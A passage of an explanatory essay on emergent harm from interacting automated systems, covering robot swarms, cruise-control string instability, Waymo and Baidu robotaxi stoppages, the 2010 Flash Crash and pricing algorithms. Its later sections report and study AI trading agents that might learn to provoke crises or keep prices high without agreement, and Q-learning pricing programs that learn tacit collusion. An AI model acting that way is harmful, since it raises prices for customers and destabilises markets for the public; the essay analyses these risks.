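Both papers called for something like an immune response, in which healthy robots recognise a faulty one and deal with it. Timmis, Ismail and colleagues (2016), in *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems*, developed this idea for robots with nearly flat batteries. Such a robot can have too little power to drive but enough to signal. In their test, four e-pucks kept signalling for 26 to 30 minutes after their wheels stopped.

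In a simulation of ten robots, two robots stranded with flat batteries only delayed the swarm, but three stopped it. The researchers first had the nearest healthy robot donate some of its energy, then tried splitting the donation among three robots. Both methods brought the whole swarm to the beacon when one or two robots failed. When three or more failed, the swarm still fell short, and in some trials the donors ran low on energy. The researchers therefore copied the granuloma, a cluster of immune cells that walls off an infection, and they report that this version let the simulated swarm continue. The approach is promising for flat batteries, but it can't repair faults such as a broken motor.

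O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, points out that most existing robots can't repair themselves or one another in the field. The easiest alternative is to shut a faulty robot down and leave it there, which turns it from an anchor into an obstacle. In his simulations, working robots spent extra time near a dead one as they steered round it, so they were more likely to break down there too. The cluster then grew and became harder to pass. In an arena with three narrow corridors, dead robots could block the way completely.

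O'Keeffe proposes sending worn robots back to base while they can still drive. With his fault-detection software, this roughly doubled the material the swarm collected in many of the tests. But much of the gain came from timing, because the software raised the alarm too early for the shutdown method to work at its best. When he gave that method the best possible timing, the two usually performed about equally well. Early return still has the advantage that somebody can repair and reuse the robots.

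It also gives up part of the original promise that a swarm could tolerate losing robots. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) goes further and lets robots form temporary hierarchies, restoring some central control to handle intermittent faults. Other researchers still test mainly for harmless failures. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), failed robots stop taking part, and the paper presents these trials as representative, not as a worst case.

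### One bubblebot or a hundred

Fault tolerance is only part of safety, since a swarm without faults can also do damage. *A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) proposes ten questions for engineers to answer before they release a swarm. Four concern ethics, the law, accountability and whether users can intervene. The other six cover physical harm, harmful behaviour and security, with one question on each for the single robot and one for the swarm.

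Their example is a set of 100 small floating robots called bubblebots. The robots spread out over an enclosed harbour, measure pollution and light up to show their readings. They also share information and regroup to mark the pollution's source.

| Risk | One bubblebot | The swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | A seabird or fish swallows it | The robots gather in one place and damage boats |
| Harmful behaviour | A disturbed sensor makes it show the wrong colour, which worries people nearby | The swarm misses pollution, or a false alarm disrupts the harbour |
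| Security | A hacker reprograms it | An attacker adds robots with false readings, or plants fake pollutants |

The separation is useful because a robot can pass every test on its own and still be part of a dangerous swarm. For example, a hundred bubblebots together may scratch a boat even if each is too light to do so alone. Hunt and Hauert therefore suggest programming the robots to avoid crowding.

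Some of Hunt and Hauert's other safeguards look less secure. They say an operator can easily stop the swarm with a message that spreads from robot to robot, but the message would depend on the swarm it is meant to stop, much as the ARPANET's repair depended on the failed network. They also want broken robots to switch themselves off, which fits the finding that dead robots do less harm than half-working ones, but a robot must first detect that it is broken.

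### Imagined swarms and their social costs

Winfield and colleagues extended this checklist to society. Their method follows a British standard, BS8611, which defines ethical harm as anything likely to damage psychological, social or environmental well-being. Before the design starts and again after testing, a team of designers and affected people lists what could go wrong, rates each risk as high, medium or low, and proposes a remedy. Once the swarm is in use, a governance board can demand changes and order investigations.

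They tried the method on four fictional swarms:

- **Neighbourhood couriers.** Small delivery robots could gather on roads or block hospital entrances. They could also take work from delivery staff and collect images of people's homes. The assessment rates two social risks as high: that residents don't trust the robots, and that poorer communities go without them.
- **Firefighting drones.** Thirty large aircraft patrol California. They might put out fires that people lit on purpose, such as controlled burns, and some communities might mistake them for military drones.
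- **Floating pollution sensors.** Wrong readings could cause panic or destroy trust, and people might not know who is responsible for the robots. The robots could also clump together into "robot-bergs".
- **Cancer-fighting nanorobots.** One nanorobot probably does nothing noticeable, but trillions interacting in a body could injure the patient. A patient who withdraws consent would need a way to stop the swarm and clear it out.

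The researchers made the ratings themselves and describe the process as subjective. Many of the harms have little to do with emergence, since a centrally controlled fleet of robot couriers would threaten the same jobs and raise the same questions about access and privacy. Blocked entrances, robot-bergs and injuries from nanorobots depend much more on how the machines interact.

The paper repeats the claim that a swarm's robustness to breakdowns comes "for free", which is surprising because Winfield's experiments with Bjerknes had given good reason to doubt it.

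Winfield and colleagues knew of no commercial use of a robot swarm when they wrote, so the harms in their assessment are forecasts. The failures in the other studies took place in laboratories and simulations. None of this work documents an injury or loss that a decentralised swarm caused to the public.

### The fire at Erith

The closest real event was a fire on 16 July 2021 at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where robots drive across a large grid and lift crates of groceries from the stacks below. Ocado said three robots had collided. About 100 firefighters came, and the company had to cancel customers' orders.

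A central system directs the movements of Ocado's swarm-like robots, so the fire provides little evidence about the dangers of decentralised control. It could still be a case of emergent harm, because centrally controlled machines also interact.

The collision was emergent if the robots and the control system all worked as designed, since robots running separately can't collide. If a wheel or a radio link failed, the cause was a plain fault. If the central system sent two robots to the same place, it was probably a software error. Ocado's brief public explanation didn't establish which of these happened. A plain fault or a software error seems more likely than emergence, because the control system's job is to keep the robots apart.

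## Driverless and driver-assisted cars in traffic, 2008–2026

Each driver on a public road, human or automatic, reacts mainly to the car in front, with no central system like Ocado's to keep the cars apart. These reactions can cause a traffic jam even when nothing blocks the road.

In 2008, the Japanese physicist Yuki Sugiyama and his colleagues showed that a traffic jam can form without a bottleneck. Traffic researchers call this a phantom jam. About 20 drivers started evenly spaced on a circular track with no junctions or narrow points. Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009) reported in *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* that a jam appeared about ten minutes after such a start. Cars left the front of the jam while others joined the back, so the jam moved backwards round the track. Small differences in speed die out below a critical density of cars and grow above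 it.

The drivers in Sugiyama's experiment were all human, but a car that automatically follows the one ahead joins the same chain of reactions, and can make phantom jams rarer or more common.

### String stability

A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance doesn't grow as it passes from car to car. Suppose that the first car briefly slows down. The amplification ratio is the speed that one car loses divided by the speed that the car ahead of it lost. If every car has the same ratio, then after *n* cars

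disturbance = first disturbance × ratioⁿ

The line is string stable if the ratio is no higher than 1 for any disturbance, whether sudden or gradual. With a ratio of 1.1, each car slows by 10% more than the car ahead, so a drop of 3 km/h at the front grows by a factor of about 6.7 (1.1²⁰) to 20 km/h twenty cars back. With a ratio of 0.9, the same drop would shrink to less than half a kilometre per hour.

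### Seven cruise controls on the road

Adaptive cruise control measures the distance to the car ahead and adjusts the speed to keep a chosen gap. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. The researchers couldn't read the manufacturers' software, so they fitted a simple rule to each car's behaviour:

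acceleration = k₁ × (gap − η − t_h × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

Here η is the gap at a standstill and t_h is the time gap, the number of seconds by which the car follows. The number k₁ sets how strongly the car responds to a wrong gap, and k₂ how strongly it responds to a difference in speed. The full model also includes a delay in the sensors. Without that delay, a few lines of algebra reduce string stability to one condition:

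k₁t_h² + 2k₂t_h ≥ 2

None of the cars comes close to meeting the condition. At their shortest and longest following settings, the left side, calculated from the fitted values, is between 0.30 and 0.89, and the sensor delay makes the condition even harder to meet. If its responses stayed the same, Vehicle A would need a time gap of at least 2.5 seconds, but its shortest setting is 0.8 seconds. Longer gaps would help, but fewer cars would fit on the road.

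Using the full mathematical model, including the delay, Gunter and colleagues found all seven car models string unstable at both settings. They then tested this with seven cars of type A following a lead car at 50 mph. When the lead car slowed by 6 mph, each follower braked harder than the one ahead, and the speed loss grew by an average factor of about 1.23 per car. The last car slowed by about 25 mph, which took it below the cruise control's minimum speed and returned control to the driver. The mathematical model had predicted a loss of only 21 mph for that car, so it may underestimate the problem.

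The growing disturbance meets both conditions for emergent harm, because each car follows the one ahead as its makers intended and a car alone has nothing to amplify. But nobody was hurt, and the researchers didn't compare cruise control with human drivers, so the result doesn't show that it makes traffic worse than they do. The researchers said that the systems might still do better. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), which reported an earlier test of one electric car, found that a string-unstable system could still damp some disturbances in lines of moderate length.

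### One car that smooths the traffic

The same sensitivity can be useful. Stern, Cui and colleagues repeated the ring experiment in Arizona with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre track (*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, 2017). Once waves had formed, the team changed how one car drove.

That car's target speed was the average speed of the traffic. It let a gap open when the car ahead sped up and used up that gap, instead of braking, when the car ahead slowed. This gave the human drivers behind it a steady car to follow. A computer controlled the car's speed in two of the experiments, and a trained driver did in the third. The changes below compare traffic during the waves with traffic during the best period of control.

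| Experiment | Control of the one car | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Hard braking | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Computer, with a target speed from an observer | −81% | −43% | −99% | +14% |
| B | Human driver, with a target speed from an observer | −50% | −22% | −76% | +10% |
| C | Computer that estimated the average speed itself | −55% | −28% | −74% | −2.5% |

In Experiment A, the waves returned when the researchers set the target speed to 8 metres per second, slightly faster than the traffic could flow, and faded when they lowered it to 7.5. Experiment B shows that the improvement comes from how the car is driven and doesn't require automation. In Experiment C, the fully independent computer calmed the traffic but didn't increase the flow.

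A single-lane ring is also an easier setting for this method than a motorway, where other drivers can cut into the gap. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports a test on the four-lane I-24 near Nashville, part of an experiment with 100 automated vehicles. In that test, one car driving differently in one lane also reduced the swings in speed. This supports the main result outside the laboratory, though one successful car is weak evidence about ordinary daily traffic.

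### What a radio link adds

Cruise control reacts only after the gap or speed has changed. With vehicle-to-vehicle communication, a braking car can transmit its deceleration by radio, and the car behind can start braking almost at once.

In the simple rule above, suppose that each car also adds a fraction *c* of the acceleration that the car ahead reports. The condition for string stability becomes

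k₁t_h² + 2k₂t_h ≥ 2(1 − *c*)

For Vehicle A at its shortest setting, the left side is 0.59, which is well below 2 but enough if *c* is at least 0.71. The same car at the same distance can therefore become string stable by receiving the information earlier.

Late messages reduce this gain. With *c* at 0.8, the simplified line remains stable if messages arrive half a second late. If they arrive a full second late, the worst disturbances grow by about 7 percent per car, or almost fourfold over twenty cars. If the messages stop altogether, growth returns to about 13 percent per car, or more than elevenfold over twenty cars. These calculations leave out the sensor delay, so a real car has less room for error.

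Cars typically send such messages ten times a second, so losing one does little damage. A long interruption is more serious, especially if the cars were relying on the link to follow each other closely. They must then brake to restore a safe distance, which creates a new disturbance. Interference could also break the link for many cars at once.

Supporters of vehicle-to-vehicle communication make a strong case that cars without radios already interact, but through a slower and poorer channel, since each has to guess from the movement of the car in front. A radio can also report a car that has braked several places ahead or is approaching round a corner, where the receiving car's sensors can't detect it. The American road safety regulator estimated in 2014 that left-turn and junction warnings could prevent up to 592,000 crashes and save 1,083 lives a year.

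Connected cars can also bring benefits before every car has a radio. Gunter and colleagues cite road experiments in which connected cruise control achieved string stability even with human-driven cars in the line. And if a connected car keeps a distance that its sensors can handle alone, losing the link leaves it no worse off than an ordinary car today. This argument is convincing, but keeping that distance gives up some of the extra road capacity that very short gaps would provide.

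### Drivers that learned separately

A shared message helps only if the cars respond in compatible ways. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call it miscoordination when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In a driving experiment in their appendix, separately trained driving agents failed at "zero-shot" coordination, which means working together without having practised together.

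For example, an ambulance might come up behind two driverless cars on a narrow road, one of which has learned to make way by moving left and the other by moving right. The ambulance could get through if both cars moved the same way, but together they block it. Testing either car only among copies of itself would not reveal the problem.

The experiment put no member of the public at risk. Road traffic has an advantage over many other settings because governments can impose one convention on everybody. But conventions don't cover every situation, and several companies' fleets increasingly share the same streets. In the fleet incidents so far, the cars that got in one another's way mostly belonged to a single company.

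### Honking in a San Francisco car park

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In the summer of 2024 it began using a car park in San Francisco's South of Market district, and people in the surrounding flats soon complained of honking at night, sometimes at four in the morning.

That August, Waymo explained that it had recently programmed its cars to honk when another car reversed too close to them. This worked on the street, but in the car park Waymo's cars were constantly manoeuvring around one another, so they kept triggering one another's horns. Waymo changed the software to stop the honking there.

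The case clearly passes the test, because every horn worked as intended and a car alone in the car park would have had no reason to honk. The harm was lost sleep for neighbours who had nothing to do with the taxis. As with the book about flies, the loop was easy to understand and fix once somebody outside the company noticed it.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes with their hazard lights flashing.

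Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they should go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

A queue of this kind changes abruptly once it passes its limit. If the staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 50 arrive, nobody waits long. If 90 arrive, the backlog grows by 30 every minute. After twenty minutes it contains 600 requests, and the newest will wait ten minutes. (These figures are only an illustration, since Waymo's account gives none for its staff.)

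The waiting cars could then have created more work for the same staff. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He speculates that poor handling of the queue could have caused delays to spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would produce. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

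The power cut was an outside fault, but the backlog of requests still meets the test. The requests were a deliberate precaution, and a single car at a dark junction would normally have received a quick answer. The cars affected one another because they shared the street and the attention of the remote staff. Adding cars that made such requests, without adding staff to answer them, made the precaution less safe for each car.

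During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to city officials cited in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The Voice of San Francisco gives the exact number as 1,593, from Waymo's filing with the state regulator. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably confused stoppages with cars, since Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the company's entire fleet at just over 2,500 cars across five metropolitan areas.

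Those harmed included other drivers, bus passengers and anyone who needed an ambulance or a fire engine. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters, and that workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car keeping a fire engine from an active fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. One emergency worker spent 53 minutes on the company's hotline, mostly on hold, according to city records cited in *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026).

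It is unclear how much of the day's congestion the robotaxis caused. Waymo blames most of it on the scale of the outage and the dark signals, which is plausible, though the company has an obvious interest in saying so. It has since begun giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with less help, which should shorten the queue in the next blackout. The engineer Philip Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that the cars can also handle an earthquake, which could overload the staff even if the cars knew which signals were dark.

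On 4 July 2026 Waymo cars got stuck again, in the traffic after San Francisco's fireworks. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, counts about a dozen, while The Machine Record's headline is *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of battery and had to be towed, which added to the delays for people trying to get home. Crowds and road closures were the main cause, so this incident is much weaker evidence of emergent harm than the December backlog.

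### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

In the largest known robotaxi stoppage in China, cars run by the Chinese internet company Baidu began to halt on the roads of Wuhan at about nine in the evening. Police counted more than 100 stopped cars and blamed a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports that some stayed inside for nearly two hours.

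Police reported no injuries when Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan. A commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that several drivers ran into the vehicles ahead. It attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a rule that each car should stop where it was. This is credible, but FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had still not published a detailed account of the cause.

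If the commentary is right, most of the harm fails the second part of the test. The cars stopped together because they relied on the same connection, and none of them had to react to another. A single car that lost its connection would also have stopped in a fast lane and endangered its passengers and the drivers behind. Only the wider congestion depended on many cars stopping at once.

The two problems needed different remedies. Reducing San Francisco's backlog required fewer requests or a better way to handle them together, while a car in Wuhan needed a safe way to leave the road without outside help. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June, would require driverless cars to manage on their own when communication or remote assistance fails. Baidu's cars returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mainly in the suburbs.

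## Trading algorithms and sudden market falls, 2010–2026

A trade on an exchange changes a price that thousands of programs receive at once, and many of them respond within milliseconds. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 or 6 percent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Trading programs played a large part in the Flash Crash, as it is now called. Some writers also cite it as a warning about autonomous weapons.

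### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

The main official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, which staff of the CFTC and SEC, two American market regulators, published in September 2010. It centres on the E-Mini, a futures contract, then worth about $55,000, that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 in the afternoon, New York time, the standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. The crash then went as follows:

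1. **2:32.** A mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.
2. **Up to 2:41.** High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and hold little for long, bought many of these contracts. They built up a net holding of about 3,300.
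3. **2:41 to 2:44.** These firms sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and traded nearly 140,000 in all. The price fell by about 3 percent. As volume rose, the mutual fund's program sold faster.
4. **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** The fast traders bought and resold contracts among themselves. They traded more than 27,000 but ended up with only about 200 more than before. The price dropped another 1.7 percent, to 1,056 points.
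5. **2:45:28.** The exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. Offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remained.
6. **2:45:33.** Trading resumed and the price began to rise. The mutual fund's program finished selling at about 2:51.

The regulators did not name the seller, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, a company in Kansas. The seller had made an earlier sale of this size much more slowly, taking more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts through manual trading and programs that also considered price and time.

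By the end, so few buyers were left that a small sale could move the price a long way. Duffy (2010), the chairman of the company that runs the exchange, told a Senate committee that the price fell the last 12.75 points in about half a second, on the sale of 1,100 contracts. He also said it climbed from 1,056.75 to 1,097 in the three minutes after the pause.

A second crisis then hit individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that stopped automatically after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. Some of these firms withdrew altogether. The remaining orders included "stub quotes", placeholder orders to buy or sell at absurd prices that nobody expected to use. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

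### How volume fed on itself

The programs communicated through orders and prices, not direct messages. Shared signals of this kind also connected the two booksellers' programs on Amazon. The exchange published completed trades and the standing offers closest to the current price, but not who had made them. A program could therefore detect that volume was high, but not that a few firms were trading the same contracts among themselves.

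A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose that a program sells 10 percent of the previous minute's volume, and that other investors trade 9,000 contracts a minute among themselves. Each contract the program sells then changes hands a certain number of times, counting the first sale. The rule for the next minute is

next sales = 10% × (9,000 + current sales × trades per contract)

If the program starts with 1,000 contracts a minute, its sales develop like this:

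| Minute | 1 trade per contract | 5 trades per contract | 15 trades per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 2,400 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 4,500 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 7,650 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,750 | 12,375 |

If each contract is traded five times, the program's sales level off at 1,800 contracts a minute, but at fifteen trades per contract they keep growing until it has nothing left to sell. The threshold is ten trades per contract, where each contract sold leads the program to sell one more. For a 9 percent rule, the threshold is about eleven. Reselling raises volume without bringing in new investors who want to keep the contracts, so the program sells faster even though demand hasn't grown.

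### The dispute over the cause

The CFTC and SEC blamed the interaction between the sell program and other trading algorithms in an already stressed market. If they are right, most of the crash meets the first condition for emergent harm, because the sell program and the fast traders' programs did what their owners set them to do. The seller can still be at fault for choosing a program that ignored the price.

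The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), disagreed, arguing that bad economic news had already made investors pessimistic and that the seller accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. It added that the program sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising.

These objections are weaker than they look. A program that bases its sales on the previous minute's volume sells a smaller share of current volume when trading is growing. If volume doubles in a minute, 9 percent of the old volume is only 4.5 percent of the new, so the rule could produce a share below 5 percent in a surge. The sales during the recovery do show that the order alone can't explain the crash. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes of falling prices and the remaining 40,000 in less than six minutes of rising ones. The faster selling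 did no visible damage because buyers had returned. This suggests that the program's effect depended on the state of the market around it, as an emergent explanation would predict. Bad news is a poor explanation for a fall that reversed after five seconds, since nothing about Greece had changed.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) provide the most detailed evidence on high-frequency traders, drawn from confidential records of every E-Mini trade and the account behind it. In a 2014 draft, they concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last offers at a price before slower traders could. In the journal version, they dropped that wording and made the narrower claim that high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell.

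In that version, Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 high-frequency accounts among more than 15,000. On the three days before the crash, these accounts made about 34 percent of the sales that accepted a standing offer to buy, and 55 percent of such sales in the last hundred contracts before the price moved down. They behaved similarly on 6 May. They never held a net position of more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000.

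This is good support for calling the fast traders' part emergent. The same behaviour that did little harm on an ordinary day sped up Thursday's collapse because market conditions had changed. However, the study does not settle the cause, because it covers completed trades but not cancelled orders.

In April 2015, five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing, which means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. On the day of the crash, his program kept large offers to sell E-Minis on the market, at times worth about $200 million, and moved them as the price changed so that nobody would accept them. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, and a judge sentenced him in 2020 to a year of home confinement.

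The case against Sarao contradicted regulators' 2010 finding that market manipulation had not caused the plunge (New York Times, quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). But Sarao did not plead guilty to causing the crash, and the authorities said only that he had contributed to the imbalance between buyers and sellers. By their timeline, he switched his program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall. His part was instructed harm, because he set the program up to deceive other traders. The other programs' behaviour afterwards could still be emergent.

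The most plausible explanation is that several ordinary causes, including bad news, a careless sale and probably some deception, weakened the market, and that the interaction of trading programs then turned the decline into a crash. Nobody can rerun the afternoon with one participant removed, so the second condition of the test remains unproven.

### Who lost money

To limit their losses, many private investors had left stop-loss orders, which instruct a broker to sell if a share falls to a certain price. That afternoon, these orders triggered sales in a market with almost no buyers, which pushed prices down further.

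The exchanges cancelled all trades at prices 60 percent or more away from those at 2:40, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities. Investors whose losses were just below the limit got nothing back. For example, someone who sold a $40 share at $15 recovered it, but someone who sold at $20 did not.

That September, Mary Schapiro, then the head of the SEC, said the half-hour had triggered more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders. As an illustration, she calculated that the investors would have lost over $200 million if each order had sold at 10 percent below the closing price. Nobody has published a full count of the losses. The harm reached the public but was small for a market in which $56 billion of shares changed hands in twenty minutes. Over 98 percent of those shares traded within 10 percent of their 2:40 price, and people who kept their shares lost nothing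 from the crash itself.

### How a pause breaks the loop

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading when prices move too far. Under the one that ended the fall in E-Minis, the exchange stops all trades for five seconds if completing a chain of stop-loss orders would push the price outside a permitted range. For the E-Mini, that range was six index points in either direction. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then finds a new opening price through an auction.

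The pause interrupts the loop in two ways. Fast traders can't pass contracts to one another, so they create no new volume for a sell program to follow. Buyers also have time to enter bids, which the auction collects before selling resumes. The second effect probably mattered more in 2010, because a five-second pause barely reduces a minute's volume and the mutual fund's program sold faster after the pause than before it.

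The automatic stops at individual share-trading firms instead deepened the fall, because each firm protected itself by leaving the market while sell orders continued to arrive. A pause calms a market if it stops buyers and sellers together, but it can deepen a fall if it removes mainly buyers. AT&T's telephone switches had the same weakness in 1990, when each shut down to protect itself.

Within weeks of the 2010 collapse, the SEC and the exchanges were arranging pauses in the trading of individual shares. A later system keeps each share's price within a moving band around its recent average and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge for fifteen seconds. Separate rules stop the whole American share market for fifteen minutes after a 7 percent fall. These rules halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time without a collapse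 like that of 2010.

Circuit breakers can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused individual securities nearly 1,300 times. Many of these securities were funds, which traders struggled to value because some of the shares the funds owned were also paused. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week. It probably failed because investors rushed to sell before a pause could trap them. Most of these investors were people, but a program that anticipates a pause could do the same.

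### Crashes too fast for people

The physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues looked for much shorter crashes in individual shares. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012; revised version published 2013) counts 18,520 sudden falls and spikes between 2006 and 2011, an average of more than ten per trading day across the market. In each, the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 percent in less than 1.5 seconds.

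Johnson and his colleagues found that falls became much more frequent at durations below about 650 milliseconds, and spikes at durations below about 950. They interpreted this as a change from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone. In their model, fast programs have only a few simple strategies available, so many use the same one and buy or sell together.

The count of these sudden falls is more convincing than the explanation that programs caused them by reacting to one another. A fall that lasts half a second is too fast for anyone to intervene, but it could have another cause. Golub, Keane and Poon argued in 2012 that such events came largely from American trading rules and the splitting of trading among many exchanges. Some orders could use up all the offers on one exchange even when other exchanges had better prices. In a 2018 study, Braun and colleagues found that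 a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60 percent of the events they examined. A large order in a thin market would move the price even if no other program reacted to it.

*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) extends that work from 2007 and 2008 to 2014 and 2021, when machines did almost all the trading. It still lists human traders as a possible cause and doesn't choose a model, because any model would rest on assumptions the data can't confirm. Johnson's events are therefore good evidence that markets can move faster than people can supervise them, but much weaker evidence of emergent harm. None of these studies shows how much the public lost.

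### When everyone uses the same model

Whereas the trading programs of 2010 followed different rules from one another, central banks now worry about agents that behave alike because they are built on the same few AI models or trained on the same data. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in November 2024 that this could make markets move together more strongly. In April 2025 the Bank of England added that such agents could all sell at once in a crisis. They might also learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, or keep prices favourable to themselves without agreeing to do so.

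Suppose that twenty firms' trading agents each have a 10 percent chance of misreading a piece of news and selling. If the agents err independently, about two of them sell, and the market can probably absorb the sales. If all twenty use the same model and make the same mistakes, usually none sells, but one time in ten they all do. The average number of sellers is the same in both cases, and testing a single agent would not reveal the difference.

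The experimental evidence is mixed. In a 2025 paper for the Federal Reserve, Hansen and Lee gave language models a classic laboratory task in which traders can follow either their own information or the crowd. The models followed the crowd less often than people had, although instructions to maximise profit could make them follow it when that was profitable. This is encouraging about herding, but copies of one model can make the same mistake without following one another.

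There is less evidence from real markets. In August 2007, several investment funds that used similar mathematical strategies suffered heavy losses within days. Khandani and Lo suggest that one fund sold its holdings quickly, which lowered the value of the others' holdings and forced them to sell too. They inferred this from a simulated strategy because the funds' records were secret. People, rather than algorithms, made many of the decisions to sell. The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that some AI-driven funds had traded more heavily in the turmoil of March 2020, but this doesn't show that they sold together or that a shared model was the reason.

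None of these institutions identified a market fall caused by agents built on similar language models, so their warnings are still forecasts. The data needed to test them are also missing. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board reported that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. Unless regulators know which firms rely on which model, they will struggle to tell whether a shared model or bad news caused a sell-off.

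## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without agreement, 2017–2026

Economists worry that pricing programs could learn not to compete, keeping prices too high for years. Customers may never notice this harm, whereas a market crash is obvious within minutes.

Companies in a cartel agree to keep prices high. In tacit collusion, companies keep prices high without an agreement, by watching and responding to one another's prices. For example, when one of two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road cuts its price, the other sees the new sign and matches it within the hour, so the first gains few customers and both earn less. Once both owners expect this, neither cuts. A station can also invite the other to raise its price by going up two cents and waiting. If the other follows, both earn more; otherwise, the first goes back down.

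The two booksellers' programs on Amazon in 2011 also set prices in response to each other's, but they followed fixed rules their owners had chosen. Newer programs can work out their own rules.

### A market with two learning programs

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers of similar products, each with its own pricing program. In every period, both programs choose a price at the same time. Each unit costs its seller 1. Sellers who care only about today's profit end up charging about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.92. The model's demand formula gives these profits per period:

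| Prices | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| A cuts to 1.66, B stays at 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

By cutting its price, A gains 0.075 for one period. If B then charges the competitive price for good, A loses 0.114 in every later period. The cut doesn't pay if

gain today < loss per later period × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

The discount factor δ is the value today of earning 1 in the next period. Calvano and colleagues set it at 0.95, so the right-hand side is 0.114 × 19, or about 2.2, almost thirty times the gain from cutting the price. A cut would be profitable only if δ were below about 0.4. High prices can therefore last if each seller has learned to expect such a response from the other.

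The programs learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Each could charge 15 different prices and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous period, which makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. It kept a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price. After every period, it updated the one cell it had just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

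- **s** is the situation and **a** the price the program chose in it.
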